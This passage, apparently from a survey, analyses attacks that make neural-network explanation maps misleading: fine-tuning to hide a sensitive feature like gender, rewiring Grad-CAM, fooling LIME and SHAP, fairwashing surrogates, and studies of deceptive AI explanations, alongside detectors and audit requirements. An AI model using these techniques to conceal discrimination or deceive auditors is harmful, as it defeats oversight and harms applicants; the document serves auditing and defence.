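Dimanov and colleagues make a second argument, which requires no manipulation. In the workshop version of their paper, they imagine a model that decides from a single feature, such as a test score, and ignores gender. The final version uses the same example with age. Four men and one woman apply. Two of the men deserve the good outcome and get it, and the other two neither deserve it nor get it. The woman deserves it, but the model rejects her because her test score falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

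The model is as unfair as possible by two common measures: equal opportunity, which compares the success rates of deserving applicants, and equal accuracy, which compares how often the model is right. Both rates are 100% for men and 0% for women. A third measure, demographic parity, compares how often each group gets the good outcome regardless of merit. This rate is 50% for men and 0% for women, and the gap approaches 100 points as more of the male applicants are deserving.

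One woman's case can't prove anything about a real model, but the mechanism is common. A model that doesn't use gender can still disadvantage women if a feature such as a test score predicts merit less accurately for women than for men.

The explanation map for this model correctly gives gender an importance of zero, because changing an applicant's gender would never change the result. But an auditor would be wrong to conclude from this that the model is fair. No improvement to the explanation method would prevent that mistake, because the map is already correct. To judge fairness, the auditor has to compare the outcomes for men and women.

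A false explanation is a different problem. Suppose gender $t$ is 0 for women and 1 for men, and it adds $3t^2 - 2t^3$ to the score. A man then scores 1 point more than an otherwise identical woman. But the slope, $6t - 6t^2$, is zero at both 0 and 1, so the gradient explanation gives gender no importance for any applicant. The slope is positive only between those values, where there are no applicants. An auditor who relied on the map would wrongly conclude that the model ignores gender. The auditor could expose the model by changing only the gender in each application and rerunning it. The same test would find nothing wrong with the model that rejected the deserving woman.

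### Do the modified networks still use the feature?

Whether the maps of Dimanov and colleagues are false depends on which of these two models their networks resemble. The penalty could have taught a network to stop using gender, and a low importance would then be correct. Dimanov and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the networks mostly flatten the slope at real people's data and keep using the feature.

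Dimanov and colleagues trained comparison networks with the sensitive feature held constant, so that these could not learn from it. The modified networks were clearly more accurate, which suggests that they still use the feature. This is slightly surprising because other columns often reveal the same information. They note, for example, that a marital status of "husband" or "wife" reveals a person's gender. Losing a single column should then reduce accuracy only slightly, and part of the gap may come from differences in how the networks were trained.

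They also drew partial dependence plots, which show how the average output changes when one feature is changed for everyone and the others stay as they are. The plots show that the modified networks' output can still change substantially with the sensitive feature.

The explanation results point partly the other way. In the example with $3t^2 - 2t^3$, IG detects the effect of gender that the gradient misses. For a man and an all-zero baseline, IG follows the line from 0 to 1, which includes the slope in between, and gives gender an importance of 1. LIME would also detect the effect if it sampled both values. If the modified networks had only flattened their slopes at real people, both methods should still have ranked gender fairly high. Instead, gender dropped out of the top five almost as completely as with the plain gradient. This fits better with networks that really rely less on gender,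 although it could also happen if a network used gender only in combination with other features that IG moves towards their baseline values at the same time.

The networks most likely use the feature less than before the attack, but more than their maps suggest. Counting how many decisions change when only gender is changed, before and after the attack, would show how much of the change in the maps comes from reduced use and how much from concealment.

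Dimanov and colleagues used six measures from a standard fairness toolkit, including the three above, and found that the attack had no consistent effect on fairness. Depending on the dataset and feature, it made networks more unfair, made them less unfair, or left them about the same. This supports their main warning, because the attack always reduced the importance of the sensitive feature but did not consistently reduce unfairness.

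According to an appendix to the workshop version, the pattern is clearer for networks with at most five hidden layers, which became more unfair on every dataset. But the plot's scale runs from −0.35 to 0.05, and negative values mean less unfair, so the description may have the direction wrong. If so, the attack made these smaller networks fairer, and their maps were closer to the truth.

### Checking explanations against real decisions

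Most recent work on detection tests a different attack, the one on LIME and SHAP that Slack and colleagues published in 2019. Both methods query the model with artificial people who have unrealistic combinations of features. The manipulated model discriminates against real people but bases its output on a harmless "foil" feature for these queries. This attack exploits the same weakness as the gradient attacks, since the owner changes the model only where no real data exist. Sarpong and Commey recommend a matching remedy, restricting the queries to the data manifold.

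*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) introduces AXE, which checks explanations against a model's decisions for real people, and tests it on this attack. The table shows the average scores of explanations that name the feature the model really uses and of those that name a foil.

| Dataset | Manipulated models | Score for the true feature | Score for a foil |
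|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 2 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.68–0.69 |
| COMPAS | 4 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.73–0.76 |
| Communities and Crime | 4 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.76–0.77 |

AXE preferred the true explanation for all ten models. Two older measures, which alter a feature's value and record how much the output changes, failed in half of their 20 tests. Like LIME and SHAP, they rely on artificial people, so the attack fools them too.

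The test was easy because race or gender alone determined every decision. In a network like those of Dimanov and colleagues, where gender is one influence among many, gender would predict the decisions far less well, and the gap between the scores of true and false explanations would shrink. A low score also does not prove manipulation. Rawal and colleagues gave the gradient explanation a score of 0.4 and SHAP a 1.0 for one prediction of a diabetes network that nobody had manipulated.

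AXE also measures which features predict the model's decisions, which are not necessarily the features the model uses. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and most women in its data earn less than most men. Gender then predicts many of the decisions, so an explanation that names gender scores well even though the model doesn't use it. This may be an advantage for an auditor who is worried about discrimination, but it is an error for one who wants to know how the model works.

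*Rule of Thumb* (2026) proposes a new explanation method and compares it with LIME and SHAP on models with foil features. In nine of ten experiments, LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in at most 5% of cases. In the tenth, they did better but still ranked the foil first more often. *Rule of Thumb* reports that its method is immune to this attack. Like the tests of AXE, these experiments do not include networks whose owner has fine-tuned the gradients.

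### Comparing class scores

*DiffGradCAM* does deal with fine-tuned networks. It replaces the single class score in Grad-CAM with the score of the class minus the average score of all the other classes:

$$\Delta^c = y^c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \neq c} y^j$$

where $y^c$ is the score for class $c$ and $C$ is the number of classes. Anything that an attacker adds equally to every score cancels in this difference, so the attack that Srinivas and Fleuret describe has no effect on the map.

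To test its maps based on score differences, *DiffGradCAM* fine-tuned four ImageNet networks for one pass through the data, with a target similar to the frame of Heo and colleagues. The target covers 28 cells around the edge of a 7 by 7 grid. The paper chose this size to make the false maps less conspicuous, since they would be about as spread out as those of networks trained to look where people look. It compared maps of 5,000 validation images from before and after the attack, and reports that the maps based on score differences changed significantly less than ordinary Grad-CAM maps.

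The formula does not guarantee the abstract's stronger claim that the method is not susceptible to this kind of fooling. Two networks can agree on every score difference for real images and still have gradients that differ in directions leading away from the data. The theorem of Anders and colleagues is based on this fact. An attacker could also replace the single score in the penalty with $\Delta^c$. Until someone tries this, the result shows resistance only to an attacker who does not expect the defence.

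The method may be more useful for detecting manipulation. On unmanipulated networks, the version with the average score is meant to produce the same maps as Grad-CAM in about the same time, 50 milliseconds per map. An auditor could compute both maps and investigate any network where they clearly differ.

### Securing the audit itself

Cryptography can rule out some forms of cheating. A company that keeps its model secret could make decisions with one model and calculate explanations with another. *ExpProof* (2025) prevents this with a cryptographic commitment, which ties the company to one model for all inputs, and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the company calculated the explanation correctly without revealing the model. Neither would stop the attacks by Anders and colleagues or Dimanov and colleagues. In those attacks, the manipulated network makes the decisions and the explanation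 method runs on it correctly, so the proof would certify the manipulated explanations, including the 42.

If explanations are unreliable, the auditor can examine outcomes instead, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women. This would catch the model that ignored gender and rejected the deserving woman, which no explanation of gender's importance could catch. But the company may control these data too. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies how a company could alter the distribution of the data it submits so that its model appears fair, and which statistical tests would reveal the alteration. It describes this as an arms race between companies and auditors.

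In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) attack the model's outputs instead. Their algorithms make many small random changes to a model's ranking of people, such as swapping neighbours, without access to the model's internals. These changes move fairness measures towards their ideal values and reduce the SHAP importance of the protected feature to practically zero. If the company used the altered ranking for its real decisions, the measured inequality in those decisions would shrink. The attack hides discrimination only if the auditor sees the altered ranking while decisions about applicants follow the original, so an auditor could counter it by collecting decisions from the applicants themselves.

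*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) suggests that auditors should use what they already know about the task, such as the correct decisions, to judge whether a company's answers are plausible. It still describes audits that withstand advanced manipulation as an open problem. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reviews several ways to detect fairwashing, mostly for the surrogate models that LaundryML produces, and cites an earlier finding that no method can completely eliminate fairwashing in general.

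## Which explanation methods each attack breaks

An attack that distorts one method's explanation map can leave another's intact, even on the same network and image. An auditor choosing a method needs to know which attacks have broken it, which have not, and which nobody has tried on it.

The table compares nine methods under eight attacks. The experiments come from Kindermans et al. for the two shifts, Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. for the input perturbations, Viering et al. for the Grad-CAM rewiring, Heo et al. for passive and active fooling, Anders et al. for target matching, and Dimanov et al. for feature hiding. A dagger (†) marks a result inferred from how the method works rather than from an experiment. The rewiring column covers only the case where the extra feature map is the same for every image. "Not tested" means that none of these seven studies tried that attack on that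 method.

| Method | Uniform shift | Patterned shift | Input perturbation | Grad-CAM rewiring | Passive fooling | Active fooling | Target matching | Feature hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | survived | survived† | broken | survived† | depends on the penalty | not tested | broken | broken |
| Gradient times input | broken | broken | broken | survived† | not tested | not tested | broken | broken |
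| IG | depends on the baseline | depends on the baseline† | broken | survived† | not tested | not tested | broken | broken |
| Guided backpropagation | survived | survived† | broken | survived† | not tested | not tested | not tested | broken |
| LRP | broken | broken | broken | depends on how the rule treats biases† | broken | depends on the network | broken | not tested |
| PatternAttribution | survived | survived | broken | survived† | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
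| DeepLIFT | depends on the reference† | depends on the reference† | broken | survived† | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Grad-CAM | survived† | survived† | not tested | broken | broken | depends on the network | not tested | not tested |
| SmoothGrad | depends on the method inside | depends on the method inside† | depends on whether the attacker expects it | depends on the method inside† | depends on how much accuracy the attacker gives up | not tested | not tested | not tested |

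Nearly a third of the cells are empty, and an empty cell does not show that a method resists the attack. These studies did not test fine-tuning attacks on PatternAttribution or DeepLIFT. Grad-CAM's cell under target matching is also empty, but target matching would probably break it, since the backdoor of Noppel and colleagues pulls Grad-CAM-style maps towards chosen pictures whenever a trigger appears.

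### Multiplying by the input

The two shifts break the methods that multiply something by the pixel values, including gradient times input and the basic form of LRP. They don't break the gradient or guided backpropagation, because neither uses that multiplication.

IG and DeepLIFT multiply by a difference from a reference, so the result depends on whether the reference moves with the data. Nobody ran the shift test on DeepLIFT, but its outcome can be worked out. If the user shifts the image and the reference by the same picture, the corrected biases cancel the shift in both passes, and every activation that DeepLIFT compares stays the same. If the reference stays at zero, its activations change, and so does the map.

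### Relying on the gradient at one point

The plain gradient still works under the shifts, but at least some version of it fails under every other attack tested on it. The shifts change the numbers that represent the pixels without changing the slope of the score. The other attacks change the slope, either by moving the image to a point where the slope is different or by altering the network.

The results for passive fooling are the least clear-cut. Heo and colleagues only measured what happened to the coarse gradient maps when the penalty targeted LRP. The location penalty fooled these maps on 67% of images in VGG19 and 81% in ResNet50, while the top-k penalty fooled them on only 10% and 19%. When the location penalty targeted Grad-CAM instead, it fooled none of the gradient maps in either network, so the location threshold does not count every gradient map as fooled.

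PatternAttribution has a similar record for a different reason. Its patterns come from the whole dataset, and a constant shift does not alter them. But the backward pass depends on which ReLUs are on for the image being explained, and a small change to the image can switch some of them on or off. In the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which computes max(x₁, x₂), PatternAttribution gives x₁ some importance while the ReLU is on. When the ReLU is off, x₁ has no active route to the output and gets no importance, whatever patterns the method has learned. Guided backpropagation has the same weakness.

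### Averaging over several points

Averaging reduces errors in the map that differ from point to point, because they partly cancel, but it does not reduce an error that is the same everywhere.

SmoothGrad's results are mixed because it averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. An attacker who alters one image, or who fine-tunes the model to change the gradient at single images, controls the gradient at those images better than at the noisy copies around them. But the shift is the same in every copy, so averaging does not remove it.

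IG averages gradients along the line from a baseline to the image, which gives partial protection against input perturbation. If the attacker moves the image by $\delta$ and the baseline stays fixed, a point at fraction $t$ of the way along the line moves by only $t\delta$, so the average point moves half as far as the image. The same $\delta$ also has to change the gradient at many points at once, and a perturbation that works at one point may not work at another.

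The sawtooth that Viering and colleagues added to every class score should defeat the averaging in both SmoothGrad and IG, although they tested it only on Grad-CAM. In their version with a different explanation for each image, they multiply the random network's output by 10 million before it reaches the sawtooth, whose slope is 100. This adds a billion times the random network's gradient to each pixel's gradient wherever that network responds. These enormous gradients remain after SmoothGrad averages them. They also remain in IG, because the software's gradients include the sawtooth's rises but not its drops.

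Users can still detect this with IG, however, because the values of its map should add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and here the sum would be far off. Dombrowski and colleagues made this check on their own IG maps and found that 30 points along the line were enough to make the sum approximately correct. The check requires two evaluations of the network and adding up the map's values. It would not catch most of the other attacks, since an ordinary fine-tuned network still satisfies completeness.

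### Using inner feature maps

Grad-CAM's strengths and weaknesses are almost the reverse of the plain gradient's. It uses only the last convolutional layer, so a shift that the first layer cancels does not affect it. For the same reason, an attacker can control the explanation by adding a constant feature map to that layer. This map would not affect most pixel-level methods, because it does not depend on the pixels. It does not affect PatternAttribution either, because a constant map has zero covariance with everything.

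LRP is the exception because it divides each neuron's relevance among all the neuron's inputs, which now include the constant map. Suppose the ordinary inputs to a neuron add up to 10. In the flat-map version of the attack, the constant map adds another 490,000, which the bias subtracts. The effect on LRP depends on a setting users rarely think about, which is whether the rule includes the bias in its denominator. If the rule leaves the bias out, the ordinary inputs receive 10/490,010 of the relevance, and almost none reaches the pixels. If the rule includes it, the two large numbers cancel and the pixel map doesn't change.

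### Results that seem to conflict

Ghorbani and colleagues found IG the hardest method to attack, though their attacks on it still succeeded. Anders and colleagues report that one fine-tuned network fooled IG, the gradient and gradient times input together. The two findings are compatible, but it is unclear why Anders and colleagues fooled IG so easily when they had the more demanding goal of producing a complete picture of their choice.

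The datasets do not explain the difference, because both groups used CIFAR-10 and Ghorbani and colleagues found IG the most robust method there too. Their network was small and had 73% accuracy, while Anders and colleagues used a VGG-16 with 92%, but nothing suggests that IG maps are easier to fool on a better classifier. The success measures cannot be converted into each other, because Ghorbani and colleagues measured how far a map had moved from the original, whereas Anders and colleagues measured how closely it matched the 42.

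The more likely reason is that one attack changes the image and the other changes the model. Ghorbani and colleagues could change the gradients at 100 points along the line only by moving one end, the input image, and they could change each pixel only up to a fixed limit. The other end, an average image, stayed fixed. Fine-tuning the model changes the gradients at all points on the line together, and Anders and colleagues can include the IG map itself in their loss. An intermediate attack by Dombrowski and colleagues supports this explanation. They also changed the image, but without a fixed limit per pixel, and they reproduced target maps about as well for IG as for other methods.

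Anders and colleagues use example pictures to show that a single network can fool three explanation methods. Their accuracy table lists a separately manipulated network for each method, so their similarity scores probably describe each method on the network built to fool it. The pictures don't establish how reliably a single network can fool all three methods across a test set.

IG was also robust when Wang and colleagues merged a deceptive "facade" network with BERT, and completeness may be the reason. The facade's output hardly varies, so its contributions to an IG map must add up to nearly zero. A large value on one word must therefore be offset by values of the opposite sign on others. Anders and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing absolute values.

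Heo and colleagues' active fooling almost never worked on DenseNet121, but Dombrowski and colleagues, by altering the input image, manipulated its gradient maps about as successfully as those of VGG-16, ResNet-18 and AlexNet. Their only adjustment was minor: they raised β from 30 to 300 during the search instead of from 10 to 100, because at lower values the smoothed network's maps did not resemble the real ones. An image attack solves a new problem for each image, while Heo and colleagues needed one set of weights that swapped the maps of 1,100 composites. They also attacked different explanation methods and used a strict threshold. Their result is therefore weak evidence that DenseNet121 gives trustworthy maps, particularly since passive fooling of Grad-CAM succeeded on most of its images.

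The two fine-tuning studies also differ on LRP. Heo and colleagues found pixel-level LRP harder to manipulate than the coarse version. For Anders and colleagues, pixel-level LRP was if anything the easiest method to manipulate. On FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, their network that fooled LRP stayed closer to the original network's outputs than the networks that fooled the other three methods. Their images were much smaller, at most 32 by 32 pixels compared with the usual 224 by 224 for ImageNet, and the two groups used different LRP rules. Either difference could explain the disagreement, but neither study separates their effects. Input perturbation results are more consistent for this family of methods, since Ghorbani and colleagues also succeeded against Deep Taylor Decomposition in a smaller test on 100 ImageNet photographs.

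### Fooling methods that do not use gradients

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) trains a detector to tell real records from the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP send to the model. The detector passes real people to a discriminatory classifier and everything else to a harmless one based on foil features. With one foil feature, the foil displaced the sensitive feature from first place in LIME's explanations for 91 to 100% of test cases, depending on the dataset, without changing any of the model's decisions. SHAP was harder to fool. The attack worked in 84 to 100% of cases, but the model agreed with the original discriminatory one in only 75 to 91%, a poorer match than most gradient attacks achieve. The detector also has to be fairly accurate, especially for LIME. Gradient attacks also exploit the model's freedom away from real data, but they change the slope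 of the score at the real inputs, while this attack leaves the immediate surroundings of each real person alone and changes what happens further away. The plain gradient of a differentiable version would therefore still describe the discriminatory classifier, though Slack and colleagues did not test this and left gradient methods to future work.

### How surveys classify the attacks

Baniecki and Biecek reviewed more than 50 papers and sorted the attacks by whether the attacker changes the data, the model, or both. They list ten common types. Some of these are not in the table, such as poisoning the training data or choosing a biased sample for an explanation that summarises a whole dataset.

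Of the ten, the shift is closest to a backdoor that changes the explanation, but it fits none of them exactly. Their definition of that backdoor requires the altered model to give similar outputs for the original and the altered input, whereas the shift preserves predictions only when the model and the encoding change together. Their account of the sticker attack on Grad-CAM also seems backwards. They describe the trigger as a way to retrieve the original explanation, but in the network that Viering and colleagues built, the sticker brings up the false one.

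Pesce and colleagues define attacks on explanations more broadly and include the weight-randomisation check. The table omits this check because it does not preserve the model's predictions.

Sarpong and Commey (July 2026) classify explanation methods rather than attacks, defining each method by up to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, which path to follow between the two, which neighbouring inputs to sample, and what quantity to pass backwards through the layers. These choices match the pattern of failures well. The comparison input determines how the shift affects IG and DeepLIFT, the path gives IG its partial protection, and the rule for passing relevance backwards determines whether rewiring a layer affects LRP's explanation.

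The scheme is less helpful for Grad-CAM. Their overview of the five choices doesn't give Grad-CAM or the plain gradient as an example, and the five don't include the choice of layer, which the rewiring exploits. They disagree with the table on one cell, Grad-CAM under input perturbation, which neither original paper tested. Their literature search ended in April 2025 and, with one exception, covered only work published up to 2024, so it misses the attack on a vision transformer by Pesce and colleagues. Nearly everything in the table also comes from convolutional or fully connected networks.

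If different attacks break different methods, a user might combine several for protection. In an example from Baniecki and Biecek, an attacker manipulates the guided-backpropagation map of an image, but the average of three other methods' maps stays much closer to the original because the attacker targeted only one method. When the model itself is manipulated, protection depends on which methods the user combines. Averaging the gradient, gradient times input and IG would have offered little protection against the single manipulated network of Anders and colleagues, and Dimanov and colleagues fooled six methods at once by penalising one gradient. Grad-CAM and LRP make a better pair because attacks on Grad-CAM usually did not fool LRP, although attacks on LRP often fooled both.

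Disagreement between two explanation methods does not prove an attack. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Before treating disagreement as a sign of an attack, an auditor would have to measure how much the same two methods disagree on unmanipulated networks.

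## Studies of people and auditors who read the explanations

A false explanation map does harm only if someone believes it, and the attack papers did not test whether people do. Researchers compared the maps with similarity measures or judged by eye whether the attack had worked. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) argues more generally that researchers have rarely tested saliency maps on people, so they don't know whether a given problem is big enough for a user to notice.

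### A false label with a convincing map

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2022) ran the closest experiment, described in *Deceptive AI Explanations*. They trained a convolutional network to label film reviews as positive or negative, with 87% accuracy, and used Grad-CAM to highlight the words that mattered to each label. They then recruited 200 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw 25 reviews, each with a label and highlighted words, and rated on a five-point scale whether the label was correct.

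Some labels were the network's real predictions and others were reversed. Reversed labels appeared with the words that Grad-CAM highlights for the reversed class. For example, a favourable review might be labelled "negative", with its few critical words highlighted.

Participants saw genuine Grad-CAM maps, so the deception was in the label. Schneider and colleagues used the altered explanations mentioned in the abstract only to test automatic detectors. The experiment tests whether a plausible map can persuade people to accept a wrong answer, whereas the fooling attacks pair a correct prediction with a false map.

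The study kept 140 participants and 3,500 ratings after excluding people who spent less than 5 seconds per question or always gave the same answer. Average agreement was 3.74 for the real labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones, a tiny difference but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). A reader who judged every review correctly and used only the ends of the scale would average about 4.5 and 1.5. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the majority may often be fooled, though people can collectively detect the deception. They do not report what percentage of people were deceived, and it can't be calculated from the averages.

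It is also unclear how much the maps contributed, because no group saw the labels without them. Five seconds is very little time to read a film review, so some of the remaining participants may have agreed with whatever they saw.

### Detectors for altered maps

For the detectors, Schneider and colleagues altered the maps in two ways. Omission sets the importance of chosen words to zero, as a company might do with words that reveal gender. Noise multiplies each word's importance by 1 + r, where r is a random number between −k and k.

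One kind of detector is a network that receives the text, the map and the reported label, and learns from examples marked as honest or deceptive. Its accuracy rarely passed 60% on the slightest alterations, where guessing would give 50%, but exceeded 90% on strong enough ones. The abstract reports over 80% accuracy on "seemingly minor" deception, given sufficient domain knowledge. That knowledge means marked examples, which few auditors would have because someone must already know which maps are false.

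Another detector, which needs no marked examples, trains 35 substitute networks on the company's reported decisions and calculates their maps. It flags the company's maps if they differ from the average substitute map much more than the substitutes' own maps do. On the film reviews, this reliably caught noisy maps at k = 0.8 but missed some at lower k. For a word with importance $a$, the noise adds $a^2k^2/3$ to the expected squared difference, or about 21% of $a^2$ at k = 0.8. If honest networks' maps already differ by more than this, the noise is hard to detect. The auditor also has to guess roughly what kind of network the company uses.

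Both alterations change the map after the software has calculated it correctly. Schneider and colleagues did not try the detectors on fine-tuned networks like those of Heo and colleagues or Anders and colleagues. The substitute networks might work there too, because training a network only on the decisions would not teach it to produce a map showing a 42.

### Hiding race and gender from law students

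Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested misleading explanations that did not use gradients. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should and should not use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or reoffend. The students' top choices to exclude were race and gender, and their top choices to include were earlier time in jail and missed court dates.

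The researchers then built a model that used the forbidden facts and ignored the wanted ones, along with three explanations of it, each a set of if-then rules that imitates the model. The rules can leave out race because other columns in the data partly reveal it. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

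| What the student saw | Race and gender appear | Jail record and missed court dates appear | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the wanted facts only | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

About ten students saw each version, so the 9.1% is probably one person, and the 9.8-fold increase in trust is very uncertain. But a jump from about one in ten to seven in ten or more is hard to explain by chance. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared.

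This is the best available evidence on how the attack by Dimanov and colleagues might affect a reader. Their attack also hides a sensitive feature, which is what the students cared about. However, a gradient explanation would still list gender with a low rank, and a reader who distrusts any use of gender might object to that.

Two later studies used written explanations. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had a language model write persuasive explanations for wrong answers and showed them to more than 200 people. Participants trusted these nearly as much as honest explanations of correct answers, especially when the text cited statistics in a neutral tone. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports the finding stated in its title, based on an experiment in which people rated the accuracy of statements with help from an AI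 system. Because text can argue for a conclusion in a way a heatmap can't, I would not assume that either effect would be the same size for gradient maps.

### How people read maps that nobody has attacked

Other studies used gradient explanations without manipulating them. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds, and maps made with the gradient, SmoothGrad or IG, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

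Participants firmly rejected models that had learned from wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They were less sure about a model that relied on the background. Most said its explanation maps did not highlight what they expected, yet the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some participants still recommended it.

Users may not catch a fooled network, because the attacks leave its predictions almost unchanged. A user who mainly checks predictions would find nothing wrong, and one who notices a strange map may do nothing about it. Adebayo and colleagues caution that most people can recognise dogs, and that users might rely less on the labels in a task they know nothing about.

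In a follow-up with 200 people, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) warned only some participants that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal. The median rating of the flawed model was 3 among people who saw SmoothGrad maps, with or without the warning, and 4 among people who saw no explanation. The maps made people a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Only people who had been warned and used TCAV, which measures a model's reliance on a concept chosen by the user, rejected it.

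The same study found that gradient maps can raise false alarms. When the researchers added a hospital tag to an X-ray, the maps highlighted the tag even for networks that did not rely on it.

Results from medicine are similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI system's predictions, and to only 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanations, 31% were changed for the worse or were otherwise incorrect.

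*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) describes a University of Michigan experiment in which deliberately biased models lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as signs of low bone density, did not help them recover the lost accuracy. Because the clinicians followed the models despite this evidence of bias, an attacker may gain little from hiding such evidence from a busy doctor, and more from hiding it from a regulator who is looking for it.

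*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the maps more often had no effect on people's performance than improved it. The maps also led people to assume that the AI was right when it was wrong. Some of the null results may come from crude tests, since *Debiased-CAM* points out that people can answer yes-or-no questions correctly by guessing.

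People do sometimes learn how a model behaves from the maps. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), participants who had studied Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad maps of a biased image classifier were significantly better at predicting its decisions than those who had studied none. Presumably, then, false maps can mislead people.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) comes closest to the situation a fooling attack creates. It gave people saliency maps, written explanations or both in a simulated clinical setting, and varied whether the AI and the explanation were correct. People performed worse when the AI was right but its explanation contained a lot of wrong information. The faulty explanations were not adversarial, but a fooled network also pairs a correct prediction with a wrong explanation. Besides creating misplaced trust, a false map could therefore lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

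### Surrogates that look fairer than the model

Aïvodji and colleagues used surrogate models to introduce fairwashing, which means making an unfair model look fair. Their later paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), measures how much fairer a surrogate can look than the original model while staying faithful to it. Fidelity is the share of people for whom the two models give the same decision.

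High fidelity is a weak safeguard. Suppose a model approves 30 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate that approves five more women but otherwise copies every decision still agrees with the model on 95 of 100 people, yet its gap is only 10 points.

Aïvodji and colleagues used four datasets, four kinds of original model and four fairness measures. In every combination, logistic-regression surrogates could be less than half as unfair as the original model. Their fidelity stayed above 92% on census incomes, 96% on bank marketing, 90% on credit-card defaults and 81% on COMPAS. The credit-card result matters least because the original models' unfairness was at most 4 points on that dataset, compared with up to 31 points on COMPAS.

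The company builds the surrogate for the people who have demanded an explanation. Aïvodji and colleagues also tested it on people whom the company had not seen, and found that its fidelity and unfairness were similar to those for the original group. An auditor therefore may not be able to expose the surrogate by testing it on other people.

The surrogates often transferred to other models. One that agreed with a neural network on 95% of people in the census data agreed with three other kinds of model on 93 to 95%. Models trained on the same data probably make the same decision about most people, which would explain much of this. Some surrogates did not transfer under the required fairness limit, but a company could often update its model and keep the old explanation, and checking fidelity alone would miss most of these cases.

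Only part of this applies to gradient explanations. Manipulated gradient explanations also carry over to new people, as Anders and colleagues and Dimanov and colleagues showed on test data, because the manipulation is in the model's weights. But gradient maps are recalculated from whichever model is in use, so if the company replaces a manipulated network with one trained from scratch, the false maps disappear unless it repeats the attack. The fidelity figures have no direct equivalent, since a heatmap makes no predictions that an auditor could compare with the model's. The surrogate study also had no human participants, so it shows that flattering surrogates exist but doesn't test whether people believe them.

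### Deployed systems

None of the attack papers documents a manipulated gradient explanation in a deployed system. Their banks, regulators and suppliers are hypothetical, and researchers made all the manipulated networks and images themselves. Schneider and colleagues also describe possible motives for deception, such as those of an insurer who might secretly use health records, or a bank employee who might invent an explanation to refuse a loan to someone she dislikes.

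The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody fine-tunes networks to produce false maps, because outsiders seldom have the access needed to notice. But there is also reason to expect few cases, since a company that calculates its own maps can edit or replace them. Fine-tuning the network is worth the trouble only when someone else runs the explanation method.

### What an auditor needs to see

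Each attack leaves its traces in a different place, so the access that exposes one may be useless against another.

| Attack | What the auditor has to check | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted encoding | whether the map changes when the conversion of raw inputs counts as part of the model | raw inputs, preprocessing code and the network |
| Altered image | whether the image matches the one that the camera or scanner produced | the original image, from its source |
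| Grad-CAM rewiring | extra feature maps, cancelling biases and terms added to the scores | the architecture, code and weights |
| Fine-tuning towards false maps | whether the maps differ from those of the original or of freshly trained networks | the original network or the training data |
| Hidden sensitive feature | whether decisions change when only that feature changes, and how outcomes differ between groups | permission to submit test cases, and real decisions |
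| Map that appears only with a trigger | maps of inputs that contain the trigger | inputs from actual use, or the data used for fine-tuning |
| Map edited after calculation | whether recalculating the map gives the same result | the network that makes the decisions |

Schneider and colleagues urge lawmakers to give auditors access to the model itself. An auditor could then recalculate the map, which would settle the case in the last row. Access is not enough to detect fine-tuning, because a manipulated network produces the same false map for the auditor as for everyone else, so the auditor also needs something to compare it with.

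If the auditor asks for the original network, the owner could supply another manipulated copy, since the owner decides what to hand over. With the training data, the auditor could build comparison networks independently. The auditor would need several, because Black and colleagues found that unmanipulated networks trained from different starting points can differ in which features matter most.

Recent work reduces the need for some of this access. The cryptographic proofs in *ExpProof* (2025) could replace handing over the network when the only concern is that the explanation map was edited. An auditor checking for hidden discrimination may not need the weights, because AXE, the 2025 test by Rawal and colleagues, uses the model's decisions about real people.

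Auditors should also be able to choose the inputs. The 2022 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues suggest that gradient maps can confirm a model's reliance on a visible signal if the auditor already suspects it and obtains maps for the class linked to the signal, using inputs that contain the signal. An auditor who receives only finished heatmaps cannot choose the inputs or the class.
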